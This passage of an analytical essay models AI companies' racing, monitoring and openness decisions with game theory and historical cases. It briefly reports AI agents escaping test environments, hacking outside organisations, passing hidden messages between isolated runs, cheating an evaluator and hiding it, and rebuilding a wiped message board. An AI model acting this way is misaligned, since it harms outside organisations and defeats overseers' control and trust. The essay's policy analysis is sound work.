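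Suppose trust is 60%. Each company can stop now or wait, which means continuing until it learns that its rival has stopped. If a rational rival would stop immediately, stopping is worth 0.6 × 3.33 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.40. The table compares this with the value of waiting and shows what happens if the rival is waiting too.

| Average delay | If a rational rival stops now: stop / wait | If a rational rival waits: stop first / keep racing |
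|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 / 2.27 | 1.13 / 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.40 / 2.44 | 1.47 / 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 / 2.58 | 1.93 / 1.67 |

With an average delay of 10, a company that expects a rational rival to stop now will stop too. Waiting to see whether the rival stops would protect the company from being left behind by a reckless one, but if the rival has stopped, the company would probably go on creating danger for a long time before it found out. So both companies can stop immediately, but they can also both race forever if each expects the other to wait.

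With a delay of 2, a waiting company finds out sooner, so it loses less by waiting, and waiting becomes better than stopping immediately. The other company can work this out too. Neither wants to stop first, because stopping first is worth 1.47 and racing on is worth 1.67. Faster detection therefore removes the outcome in which both stop, and two rational companies now race until disaster.

With a delay of 0.5, each company would still prefer the other to stop first. But a company that stops first can now expect a rational rival to follow very soon, which makes stopping first worth 1.93. Racing forever therefore no longer makes sense for a company whose rival is waiting, and both can end up stopping, one shortly after the other.

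The boundaries between the zones of trust also depend on the delay. At an average delay of 2, companies cannot stop early if trust is below about 64%, and they will not race forever if it is above about 86%. Two companies at 60% trust could escape the race through either faster detection or slightly more trust. The employees' statement might have increased trust by showing each company that many people at its competitors would like to be able to slow down. But signing a statement takes little effort, and it is stronger evidence about the staff than about what their employers would do.

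This result is a reason to worry that slow, occasional reports could make each company comfortable waiting for the others to stop, without making any of them willing to go first. But this worry applies mainly to decisions that are hard to reverse. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company that discovers that its rival has cheated can speed up again, so it risks less by trusting the rival at the start. Pacing as Amodei describes it would be reversible, because companies would keep training models and improving them. Cancelling a data centre or disbanding a research team would be much closer to the situation in *Racing to Ruin*.

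### What could go wrong outside the models

In the model with a lag, a hidden AI model does no harm until its release. But the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment and hacked other companies ran on an internal model. If internal models can cause disasters, a secret speed-up endangers the rival throughout the lag. Cheating would then be more dangerous for the cheater too, which might discourage it. But the rival would learn of the danger only after being exposed to it, so it would have even more reason to want to see what its competitor is developing.

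The lag is also assumed to be the same for everyone and impossible to extend. Anthropic's competitors learned about its internal models fairly quickly, but only because Anthropic allowed it. A cheating company would try to hide its models for longer and could use them internally without ever releasing them. Leaks and departing staff might limit how long this could last. Still, the lag that matters for a slowdown is the one a cheater could achieve, and cooperative companies' disclosures are weak evidence of how long that would be.

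A fixed reporting lag also leaves more progress hidden as research accelerates. If AI doubles the speed of research, a company can make as much progress in three months of secrecy as it used to make in six. A reporting schedule that was frequent enough in 2025 may not be frequent enough now.

If a company in the model cheats, its rival starts racing. This partly answers Karpf's objection, since the rival can punish cheating without a regulator, and its threat is believable because racing is its best response. But the punishment is dangerous, since at a hazard of 0.15 a race is more likely than not to end in disaster within five time units. Companies in the model can rely on it because their observations, once they arrive, are always correct, so no company that keeps the promise is ever punished. A real evaluator could mistake a lucky research result for a secret speed-up and set off the race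 it was supposed to prevent. A fine or a suspended licence would be a much safer punishment, but would require the government power that Karpf has in mind.

Monitoring also has to begin early enough. Suppose the two companies are level, can see each other perfectly, and are already above the safety threshold. They could pause until safety catches up and then pace. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, they prefer this only if catching up takes less than about one time unit. If it takes longer, they would lose too much profit and run too much risk while waiting, so they keep racing. The companies would all be better off if monitoring were in place before they needed it, which is roughly what the employees called for in their statement.

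In the model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. But researchers use advanced AI models to do safety work, and Amodei thinks slowing down was pointless in 2023 because AI models were too weak to learn much from. If stronger AI models speed up safety research, pacing also slows that research, an effect the model leaves out. However, a company might move people and computing power from capabilities to safety during a slowdown, which would make pacing more attractive.

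There are also more than two serious competitors, and they aren't equally strong. *Racing to Ruin* covers groups larger than two only when everyone sees everything immediately. With delays, each company would have to watch several others, and a single company that nobody trusted could keep the rest racing. This helps explain Amodei's remark at Davos. He was confident about reaching an understanding with one competitor he knew well, but much less confident about reaching one with rivals abroad.

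The models are too pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that a disaster costs each company only its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to keep to a safe pace.

The assumption that both companies know the hazard is harder to defend. In the example, a company that estimates the hazard at 0.25 would keep to a joint slowdown without any monitoring, and one that estimates it at 0.05 would race however closely its rival watched. If one company's estimate is 0.15 and the other's is 0.05, perfect monitoring would let the first see quickly that the second was racing, but the second would still race. A slowdown could work only if the second company raised its estimate, and for that it would need evidence about safety.

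## The view that safety findings should be shared and capabilities kept secret

On this view, developers should share what they know about safety and keep quiet about capability, so that rivals become more careful but nobody learns that the race is close. For example, a company whose test caught a model deceiving its users could perhaps share that evidence, and any method it has found for preventing the deception, without revealing how good its best model is. The evidence might change the mind of a rival who doubts the danger. The main difficulties are that developers can use safety methods to go faster, and that evidence about safety is often evidence about capability too.

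### What each kind of openness does

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishes several practices that people call openness. He worries most about publishing algorithms and source code, because sharing methods shrinks the leader's lead. Suppose the leading company needs six months to build and test safety controls after its system works. With a one-year lead, it can take that time, but if everyone has its code, a less careful rival may finish first. In a close race, companies also lose ground by adopting safety measures that make their systems slower or weaker.

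On the other hand, outsiders can help make a system safe only if they know something about it. Bostrom thinks outsiders might contribute more to safety than to performance. A company soon finds out if its model performs badly, but it gets much less feedback on safety, so it can more easily fool itself about whether the model is safe.

| What a developer publishes | Does it speed up rivals? | Does it make rivals safer? | Bostrom's judgement |
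|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Yes | Somewhat, because outsiders can study the system | Risky late in the race, less so early |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Not directly, but rivals may hurry | Indirectly, because governments and others can prepare | Mixed |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Only if they reveal how the system works | Yes | Share |
| Goals, plans and governance | No | Indirectly, by building trust | Generally share |

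Algorithms published early in the race would probably have spread by its end anyway, so a company could publish freely at first and stop later. But if it keeps the option to stop, its early openness is not a believable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and such a promise is one of the main reasons people want openness.

Timing may also matter for news about capabilities, which could calm a race for years and then make its last stage more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two powers racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all human cognitive work. A leader that can confirm that its rival is years behind has time to be careful. But a follower that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

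Total silence can also weaken developers' reasons to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a developer has more reason to be careful if it expects its rivals to be careful, and it can't expect that if it knows nothing about how they work. They recommend joint safety research, explaining decisions about releases and letting visitors into the lab. They don't recommend publishing everything, and they think openness works best when rivals increase it gradually, each matching the other's last step. That way, a developer whose rival doesn't respond loses only a little.

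Their analysis uses a simple game in which each of two developers is either careful or careless. For example, a developer might get 10 if both are careful, 2 if only it is careful, 8 if only its rival is, and 4 if neither is. It then does better on average by being careful if its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

Suppose the two share a safety method that makes it easier to be careful, adding 1 to a careful developer's payoff whatever its rival does. The level of trust they need falls to 25%. If they instead share capability information that narrows the gap between them, a careless developer can take more from a careful one. If the careless one then gets 9 and the careful one gets 1, the trust they need rises to 75%. These numbers are invented, but Askell and colleagues also expect close competition to make cooperation harder.

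The static race model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman further supports this view. In that model, μ is the highest possible capability, and going from no precautions to total safety lowers a team's performance by one point. A shared method that halves this loss has the same effect as doubling μ, because capability then matters twice as much relative to caution.

| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | Disaster risk if both know both capabilities | Disaster risk if each knows only its own |
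|---|---|---|
| No shared method | 42% | 33% |
| A shared method halves the cost of safety | 23% | 8% |

Secrecy alone reduces the risk by 9 percentage points, the shared method alone by 19, and the two together by 34. In this model, making safety easier to achieve never makes the race more dangerous, but the teams have no option to wait, which affects this result.

### Why private risk estimates are dangerous

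Even developers who all care only about the common good can also cause harm, because each acts on its own estimate of the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous method.

Suppose that a step is worth −1 to the world, and that each developer's estimate of its value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer has a 16% chance of overestimating the value by more than 1, in which case its estimate is above zero and it wrongly proceeds. With five developers, the chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one proceeds about 58% of the time.

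If the five pool their estimates and act on the average, their errors mostly cancel. The average has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and only about a 1% chance of being above zero.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one wrongly proceeds | Chance that they wrongly proceed if they act on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.1% |

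Each new competitor makes a mistake more likely when estimates are private, because the most optimistic competitor decides what happens, but less likely when estimates are pooled.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a joint slowdown. If a slowdown is worth +1 and any of five developers can end it by speeding up, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly think it worthless and end it. This can happen even if all five are honest and well-meaning.

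The improvement to 1% assumes that the developers' errors are independent and their reports are honest. AI companies use similar tests, read the same papers and hire from one another, so they may all miss the same danger. If half of the variance in each estimate comes from an error that all five share, the chance that at least one proceeds is about 41%, and pooling only reduces it to about 10%. Developers also have many reasons to overstate their safety. If each of the five reported a figure 1 higher than it believed, their average would be above zero half the time, and they would do worse by trusting one another's reports than a single honest developer would do alone.

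Developers could also correct for the curse without sharing anything. Auction bidders face a similar problem. The winner is often whoever overestimated the item's value the most, so sensible bidders offer less than they think it is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, each of four developers should proceed only if its estimate is above 1. In the example, this would reduce the chance of a mistake from about 50% to 9%, but only if all four do it. A company that expects a rival to go ahead anyway would achieve little by holding back, and real companies also profit from going first.

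Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions already deal with many such cases. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the problem. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI would involve all three. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, goes further and defends acting without general consent. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform.

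The comparison with drug trials seems fair for an ordinary AI product, since a company can withdraw a bad chatbot. It is less reassuring for a published method or a model that copies itself onto other computers, because nobody can be sure of withdrawing either. Developers would gain most from comparing estimates before making decisions they may be unable to reverse.

### The Saviour's Trap

Developers can misjudge each other's safety as well as the danger of a particular step. In Tan's model, this gives them an extra reason to race. The first to deploy wins a prize worth V if its AI works, after spending I to deploy it. The loser gets nothing. If the AI fails, both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. Call the chance that a developer's AI works π. If one of the two is going to deploy, the advantage of being the one that does is

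π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival)).

If the two developers are equally safe, the last term is zero and D disappears. Even a terrible disaster then gives a developer no reason to let its rival go first, because both suffer the disaster whoever causes it.

For example, suppose that V is 15, I is 2, D is 100, and both developers' systems have an 80% chance of working. Deploying is worth 12 − 20 − 2 = −10, while letting the rival deploy is worth −20. Each developer therefore rushes to deploy, even though it would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 2.5 to 27.5, and a worse disaster would widen it.

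Now suppose that a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of working but its rival's has only 70%. Letting the rival go first seems to be worth −30, so the advantage of going first rises from 10 to 20. Tan calls the extra 10 the *saviour premium* and the situation the *Saviour's Trap*. The developer would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The premium is proportional to D, so the developers that most fear a disaster have the most reason to hurry.

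Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence safety standards, in Elon Musk's reasons for founding xAI, and in Sam Altman's case for American leadership. Each may be right about some rivals, but they can't all run the safest company. Bostrom expected this problem and warned that most groups will think they are unusually concerned with safety whether or not they are.

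The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a similar judgement in 1939. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, he realised that uranium could be used to make a bomb and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on one, and this started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

### If safety levels were public

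Suppose each developer at first believes that its own safety level is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.7, and then both learn the truth. The prize and costs stay the same.

| What the developers believe or learn | A's advantage from going first | B's advantage from going first |
|---|---|---|
| Each believes that it is at 0.8 and its rival at 0.7 | 20 | 20 |
| Both learn that they are at 0.75 | 9.25 | 9.25 |
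| Both learn that A is at 0.8 and B at 0.7 | 20 | −1.5 |

If the two competitors turn out to be equally safe, neither has the extra incentive to win that comes from believing its rival is more dangerous (the "saviour premium"), and the pressure to race falls by roughly half. Both still want to go first, because the winner still gets the prize.

If developer A really is safer than developer B, B would rather lose to A than win. Once A knows this, it doesn't have to hurry either. A can keep working on safety until deploying is worth more than doing nothing, and neither developer deploys in the meantime. So publishing safety levels could end this race, which neither developer could have done by promising to be careful.

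This good outcome depends on the size of the prize. If V were 30 instead of 15, B's advantage from going first would be 9, and it would race even though it knew it was less safe. A would then be certain that a more dangerous rival was racing, and would have as much reason to hurry as before, or more if it had previously assumed that B was equally safe. Publication would correct developers that wrongly think they are safer than their rivals, but it would not give a developer less reason to hurry if it correctly thinks so and its rival is determined to race.

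B would also have to agree about how bad a disaster would be. And no company can measure its safety level as a single number, let alone prove the number to a competitor. In practice, companies could publish the tests they ran, the failures they found and the methods they used. Others could use these to make rough comparisons.

### When developers spend safety on speed

Besides publishing its safety level, A could give B the methods behind it, raising B's level from 0.7 to 0.8. If B was going to race anyway, this is clearly good, because the chance of disaster if B wins falls from 30% to 20%. But if V is 15 and B had decided to let A go first, receiving the methods raises B's advantage from going first to 10, up from −1.5. Both then race, and one of them deploys a system that has a 20% chance of disaster and that A would otherwise have kept working on.

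Sharing safety findings may lead to *risk compensation*, where people use a system more dangerously because it is safer. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a teaching tool from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a scenario in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems cheaply and tell every company and government. The outcome depends on what those companies and governments then decide to build. Stafford and colleagues find that if competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may reduce the danger by less than expected, or even increase it.

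*notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that this can happen with only one developer. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses the capability C of the system it deploys. The chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. If life without AI is worth 1 to the developer, its payoff is C + 1 if there is no disaster and 0 if there is, so its best choice is C = S − 1. The last column below shows the case where the best available technology limits capability to 0.5.

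| Safety work (S) | Capability the developer chooses | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if capability can't exceed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 12% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 5% |

With no limit on capability, more safety work leads to more disasters. This is rational for the developer, whose expected payoff rises from 1 to about 4 as it trades some of the extra safety for a much more capable system. But people who share the danger and few of the benefits would be worse off. With the limit, safety work beyond the first few units reduces the danger, because the developer is already deploying the most capable system it can and can't trade the extra safety for more capability.

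The extent of risk compensation therefore depends on how much developers are holding back. A commenter on the post doubted that anyone in AI was holding back much, in which case safety work would simply make AI safer. The author mostly agreed about the present but thought developers could easily start holding back more once systems were powerful and dangerous enough.

By 2026 it had partly changed. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told the journalist Mills that their companies had models too dangerous to release. If a competitor shared a method that made such a model look safe enough, the company would probably release it, and some of the safety gain would be offset by wider use of a more powerful system. There is much less evidence that companies are holding back in development. Their leaders say they would like to slow down but can't do it alone, so most are presumably already training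 models about as fast as they can. Risk compensation is therefore a better reason to expect less from shared methods applied at release than to withhold methods that make training or internal use safer.

The commenter also argued that much safety research shows how large the risk is instead of reducing it. Sharing such research shouldn't cause risk compensation if it reveals that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought. It also brings developers' estimates of the risk closer together, which makes it less likely that an unusually optimistic developer will go ahead alone. So companies have a stronger case for sharing evidence of danger than for sharing methods of reducing it.

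### When a safety finding is also about capability

In 2026, one company's disclosure of a safety failure helped a competitor find failures of its own. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment had also passed messages between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had broken into the live systems of real organisations from an outside evaluator's test environment.

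Anthropic looked for these cases when it did because a rival had reported a similar problem, though it might have found them eventually anyway. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its importance until an audit in July. A company that knows what to search for can presumably recognise such a problem sooner.

The disclosure also revealed much about how capable OpenAI's agents were. For example, after OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. A rival that read this might have decided to be more careful, to work faster, or both. But the account didn't explain how to build such agents, so it could alarm competitors without directly helping them catch up. That makes it less dangerous to share than an algorithm.

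Other findings are harder to classify as either safety or capability. The evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of it redacted, was about both at once. Judging the risk that AI will improve itself too quickly requires knowing how quickly it is improving. A company therefore can't share its findings about this risk, perhaps the most important one in a race, while keeping its capabilities secret.

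A safety method may also improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *notes on risk compensation* uses it as an example of a method that makes AI more reliable and may therefore have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models. Customers want reliable models too, so a company that shared such a method would give its competitors a commercial advantage. The company would therefore have less reason to share the method, and sharing it would make the race closer.

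Bostrom supports sharing safety methods, provided they don't reveal too much else. A description of a failure, a set of test questions or a warning about a flawed training method easily meets that condition, but detailed evidence about automated research is much harder to share safely. A company can also always use the condition as an excuse to withhold findings. Since the company decides what is too sensitive, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting a secret or hiding bad news.

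### Publishing governance instead

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to avoid some of these problems. In October 2026 they asked developers to publish how they make decisions, without revealing what their models can do. Each company would say who inside it can stop a model's training or release, who outside it checks that decision, and what those outside reviewers can do if they disagree. It would also say what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it.

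They want answers that a publicity department couldn't write. Each answer needs to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and an example of when the power to stop was used or tested. They would accept "we have not yet stopped anything" as an honest answer. They find the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them the most informative number.

A company could begin publishing on its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it would lose little by going first, since it would not have to slow down or give competitors any capability information. They looked at 50 older safeguards in other fields and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule. Bostrom, too, generally welcomed openness about governance.

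Such disclosures would somewhat help a competitor judge whether a rival was reckless. If B published that it had delayed two releases after internal objections, A would have a reason to lower its saviour premium. But the evidence is indirect. A company with an excellent procedure may not know how to make its models safe, and one that changes many decisions may be careful or may have many bad plans to correct. To compare safety levels, A would still need to know what B found when it tested its models.

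The proposal would also reveal more about capabilities than it suggests. Each company would publish two "clocks", the time it takes to build a system and the time it takes to check it. If a company reported that building took six months in spring and three in autumn, its rivals would learn that its development had roughly doubled in speed. Companies would need this information to keep to a joint slowdown, but in a close race it is the kind of information that, under this view, they should keep secret.

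## How rivals have reacted to each other's progress, in history and in experiments

Whether AI competitors should publish or hide their capabilities depends partly on how people react when they learn where a rival stands. Openness should calm a race if followers usually give up when they see a strong competitor, but secrecy looks better if they usually speed up. Governments and companies have often had to react to a rival's progress, and researchers have recently put students and online volunteers in the same situation. In the best-known historical cases, people sped up when they thought a rival was ahead, but did not slow down much when they learned that it was behind. The experiment that would best distinguish between the four views would compare a dangerous race between rivals who can see each other's progress with the same race between rivals who can't, but nobody seems to have run it.

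### How the race model sorts the Cold War

In the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, learning the truth calms rivals that are far apart and alarms rivals that are close. They illustrate this with four historical cases, and say how much risk the country that was behind took in each:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
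| Rivals' capabilities public | The space race: high risk | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

They also discuss the atomic bomb project of the Second World War. Every case fits the model, but that is weak evidence for it because they chose the cases knowing how each one ended. Several also fit less well when examined closely.

### The race against a German bomb

The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942, largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German leaders decided that same year not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. The Americans didn't know this, so they spent most of the war racing a competitor that had nearly dropped out. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. (Emery-Xu and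 colleagues have him writing this to Roosevelt, who died in 1945.)

In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from building a bomb. The United States kept working at full speed and tested its first bomb the following July, two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had earlier urged Britain to start work on a bomb, left the project when he heard that the Germans had given up. Hardly anyone followed him, and he later recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity and others because they hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan.

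Better information might have prevented the race to build the atomic bomb in 1942. When that information came in 1944, it was too late to stop the race because the factories were already running and the project's leaders had other uses for the bomb.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project mainly to illustrate decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead affects who wins. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their work on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and in secret. In their interpretation, people became more secretive and less cautious as they grew more certain that effort would produce a bomb. That may be right, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which could explain both the secrecy and the haste.

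American secrecy about fission research didn't entirely work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Soviet spies supplied far more detail, but the lack of publications was itself informative. The Soviet programme stayed fairly small until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Within weeks, Stalin had made the programme a top priority.

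### Sputnik and the missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the space race as public because the Soviets demonstrated their satellite, and the missile race as private because the Soviets never backed up their claims about missiles.

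However, the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the Soviet long-range missile, so once the satellite was in orbit, everyone knew that the Soviets could build a rocket powerful enough to reach America. The Soviets had hidden only the number of missiles they had. The two races are therefore hard to put in opposite corners of the table.

The size of the gap is also a judgement made in hindsight. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the space race close because the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik, but nobody could be sure of that in October 1957.

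Sputnik is still the clearest historical example of a public demonstration making a rival hurry. The official American satellite programme, Vanguard, was running late, and its first attempt to reach orbit exploded on the launch pad in December 1957. A separate army team launched the first American satellite in January 1958. The team had had a suitable rocket since 1956, but the government had not let it attempt a satellite launch. So Sputnik changed American priorities much more than American abilities. It is weaker evidence about safety, because an exploding American rocket did no harm to the Soviets, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone.

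Khrushchev's boasts made Americans think they were losing the missile race, though the boasts didn't start it. President Eisenhower had made long-range missiles a top priority in 1955. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only four, compared with 40 of their own. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

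Emery-Xu and colleagues blame private information for this build-up. They argue that the United States took risks because it believed it was behind, and might not have taken them if the Soviets had proved their claims. But the rivals in their model are only uncertain about each other, whereas the Air Force was wrong about the Soviets.

The dates are a bigger problem, because about 96% of the American missiles came after the government had learned that it was ahead by ten to one. It had planned some of them earlier, but it could have cancelled those if fear of being behind had been the only reason for them. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, said in a 1967 speech that the United States had ended up with more weapons than it needed because in 1961 it knew how few missiles the Soviets had, but not how many they would build.

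The Americans had learned the Soviets' capability, a hidden characteristic, but could not see their plans. An AI company could be in the same position if it learned that a rival's best model was weak but couldn't see what the rival was training next. This case supports monitoring a rival's progress more than publishing a snapshot of its capabilities.

### South Africa and the quiet cases

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, starting in the late 1970s, and dismantled them around 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race, because South Africa's rivals didn't know that they had fallen behind. All six weapons were simple fission bombs, although Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the first as "thermonuclear", which would make it a hydrogen bomb and much harder to build.

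It isn't clear who those rivals were. South Africa's neighbours had no nuclear weapons programmes to speed up, and the two superpowers were decades ahead, so "small gap" describes neither case. The programme also wasn't completely secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from both superpowers made South Africa abandon the site, though it then continued the programme more quietly. The superpowers reacted by trying to stop the programme, as strong states might with any weak newcomer, but two evenly matched AI companies don't have that kind of power over each other.

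Emery-Xu and colleagues' example for the treaty is Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons and didn't. They think these countries held back because everyone could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were. But Argentina and Brazil worried mostly about each other. Both had nuclear programmes outside international inspection in the 1980s, and they gave up the military side as they began letting each other's inspectors in. This fits better with the view that restraint requires seeing a rival's progress.

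When a government watches a rival pull ahead and does nothing, few historians write about it as a race, so lists of past races tend to leave out such cases. The Soviet Union, Britain and France were flying supersonic airliners by 1969, and in 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American one. The Soviets abandoned their plans to land people on the Moon after the Americans had done it. Including more cases like these would make followers look calmer. The record of secret programmes is also skewed, because we know only about those that eventually came out.

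### When a rival's AI model changed a company's plans

The best-documented AI case is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had been cautious about releasing it to the public. *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up reviews of whether its products were fair and ethical. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February.

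This is close to direct evidence that a rival's release made a company less careful. As with the army's rocket in 1957, the news mainly changed what Google was willing to do with technology it already had. We can only infer whether the faster reviews made Bard more dangerous.

The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is more famous, but the evidence is weaker. R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone could download, performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later. But it had already said in December that the model would come out around the end of January, so R1 probably didn't change the date by much. Altman did credit R1 for OpenAI's decision to show users more of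 its models' reasoning, which it began to do in February.

After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it would speed up, and it became more open in one respect. No public evidence shows that it cut safety work because of R1. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models instead of the months it had once given them, but the newspaper attributed this to competition in general.

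OpenAI also revised its safety framework that month. It reserved the right to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it promised to check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it said it would announce any such change. Under a rule like this, learning that a rival is careless can lead a company to relax its own safeguards. News of an accident can make a company more careful, as when OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents led Anthropic to search its own records.

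### A race between pairs of volunteers

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han avoided some of the problems with historical cases, because everyone played by the same rules and nobody chose the pairs based on how their races turned out. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played one race against another person, both acting as companies developing a technology.

Each round, the two players simultaneously chose between a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and earned more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback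 rose in proportion to the share of the winner's steps that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

Working out the payoffs for a race of nine rounds shows how tempting the unsafe step was:

| The player's steps | The rival's steps | Expected points if the maximum risk is 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe | All safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
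| All unsafe | All safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| All unsafe | All unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single unsafe step is enough to beat a rival that is always safe, because a lead of even half a step wins the whole prize. But if both players keep trying to stay ahead, they end up in the last row.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe step 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. (The caption to one of the paper's charts has this the wrong way round.) Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A player's general taste for gambling, which they measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either.

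Players reacted more to what their opponents did. In the fullest version of the main analysis, seeing the opponent take an unsafe step raised a player's chance of doing the same from 50% to about 65%. This estimate is for a player who had just played safe and would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either step. Some of the increase may not be a reaction, because two players who are both reckless throughout will also appear to copy each other. In a separate analysis that allows for lasting differences between pairs, the figure drops to about 57%, and the effect is only borderline significant (p = 0.057).

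The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. If both players have just played safe, being a full step behind raises the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 57%. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who have just taken an unsafe step, those who are ahead are estimated to be more likely to take another. Averaged over all situations, a player's position has no clear effect. The effect of position is hard to isolate partly because players get ahead by taking unsafe steps, so many of the leaders were reckless from the start.

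Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as evidence of cause and effect. If players do copy each other, seeing each other's moves could help or hurt safety. A player who sees a rival take an unsafe step may take one too, but a player who sees a rival playing safe has some reason to do the same, and a joint slowdown would depend on that second response.

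The experiment can't show which effect is larger, because in all three versions both players saw each other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Milinski and colleagues' climate game has the same limitation.

### Experiments that change what players see

*Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) is the closest thing to a test of hidden against visible rivals. In the experiment, 400 students guessed whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. Before each guess, a student turned over between 5 and 15 cards. Students could turn over only 100 cards in each part of the experiment, so they could make many quick guesses or a few careful ones. Each correct guess earned a point, and each wrong guess lost one.

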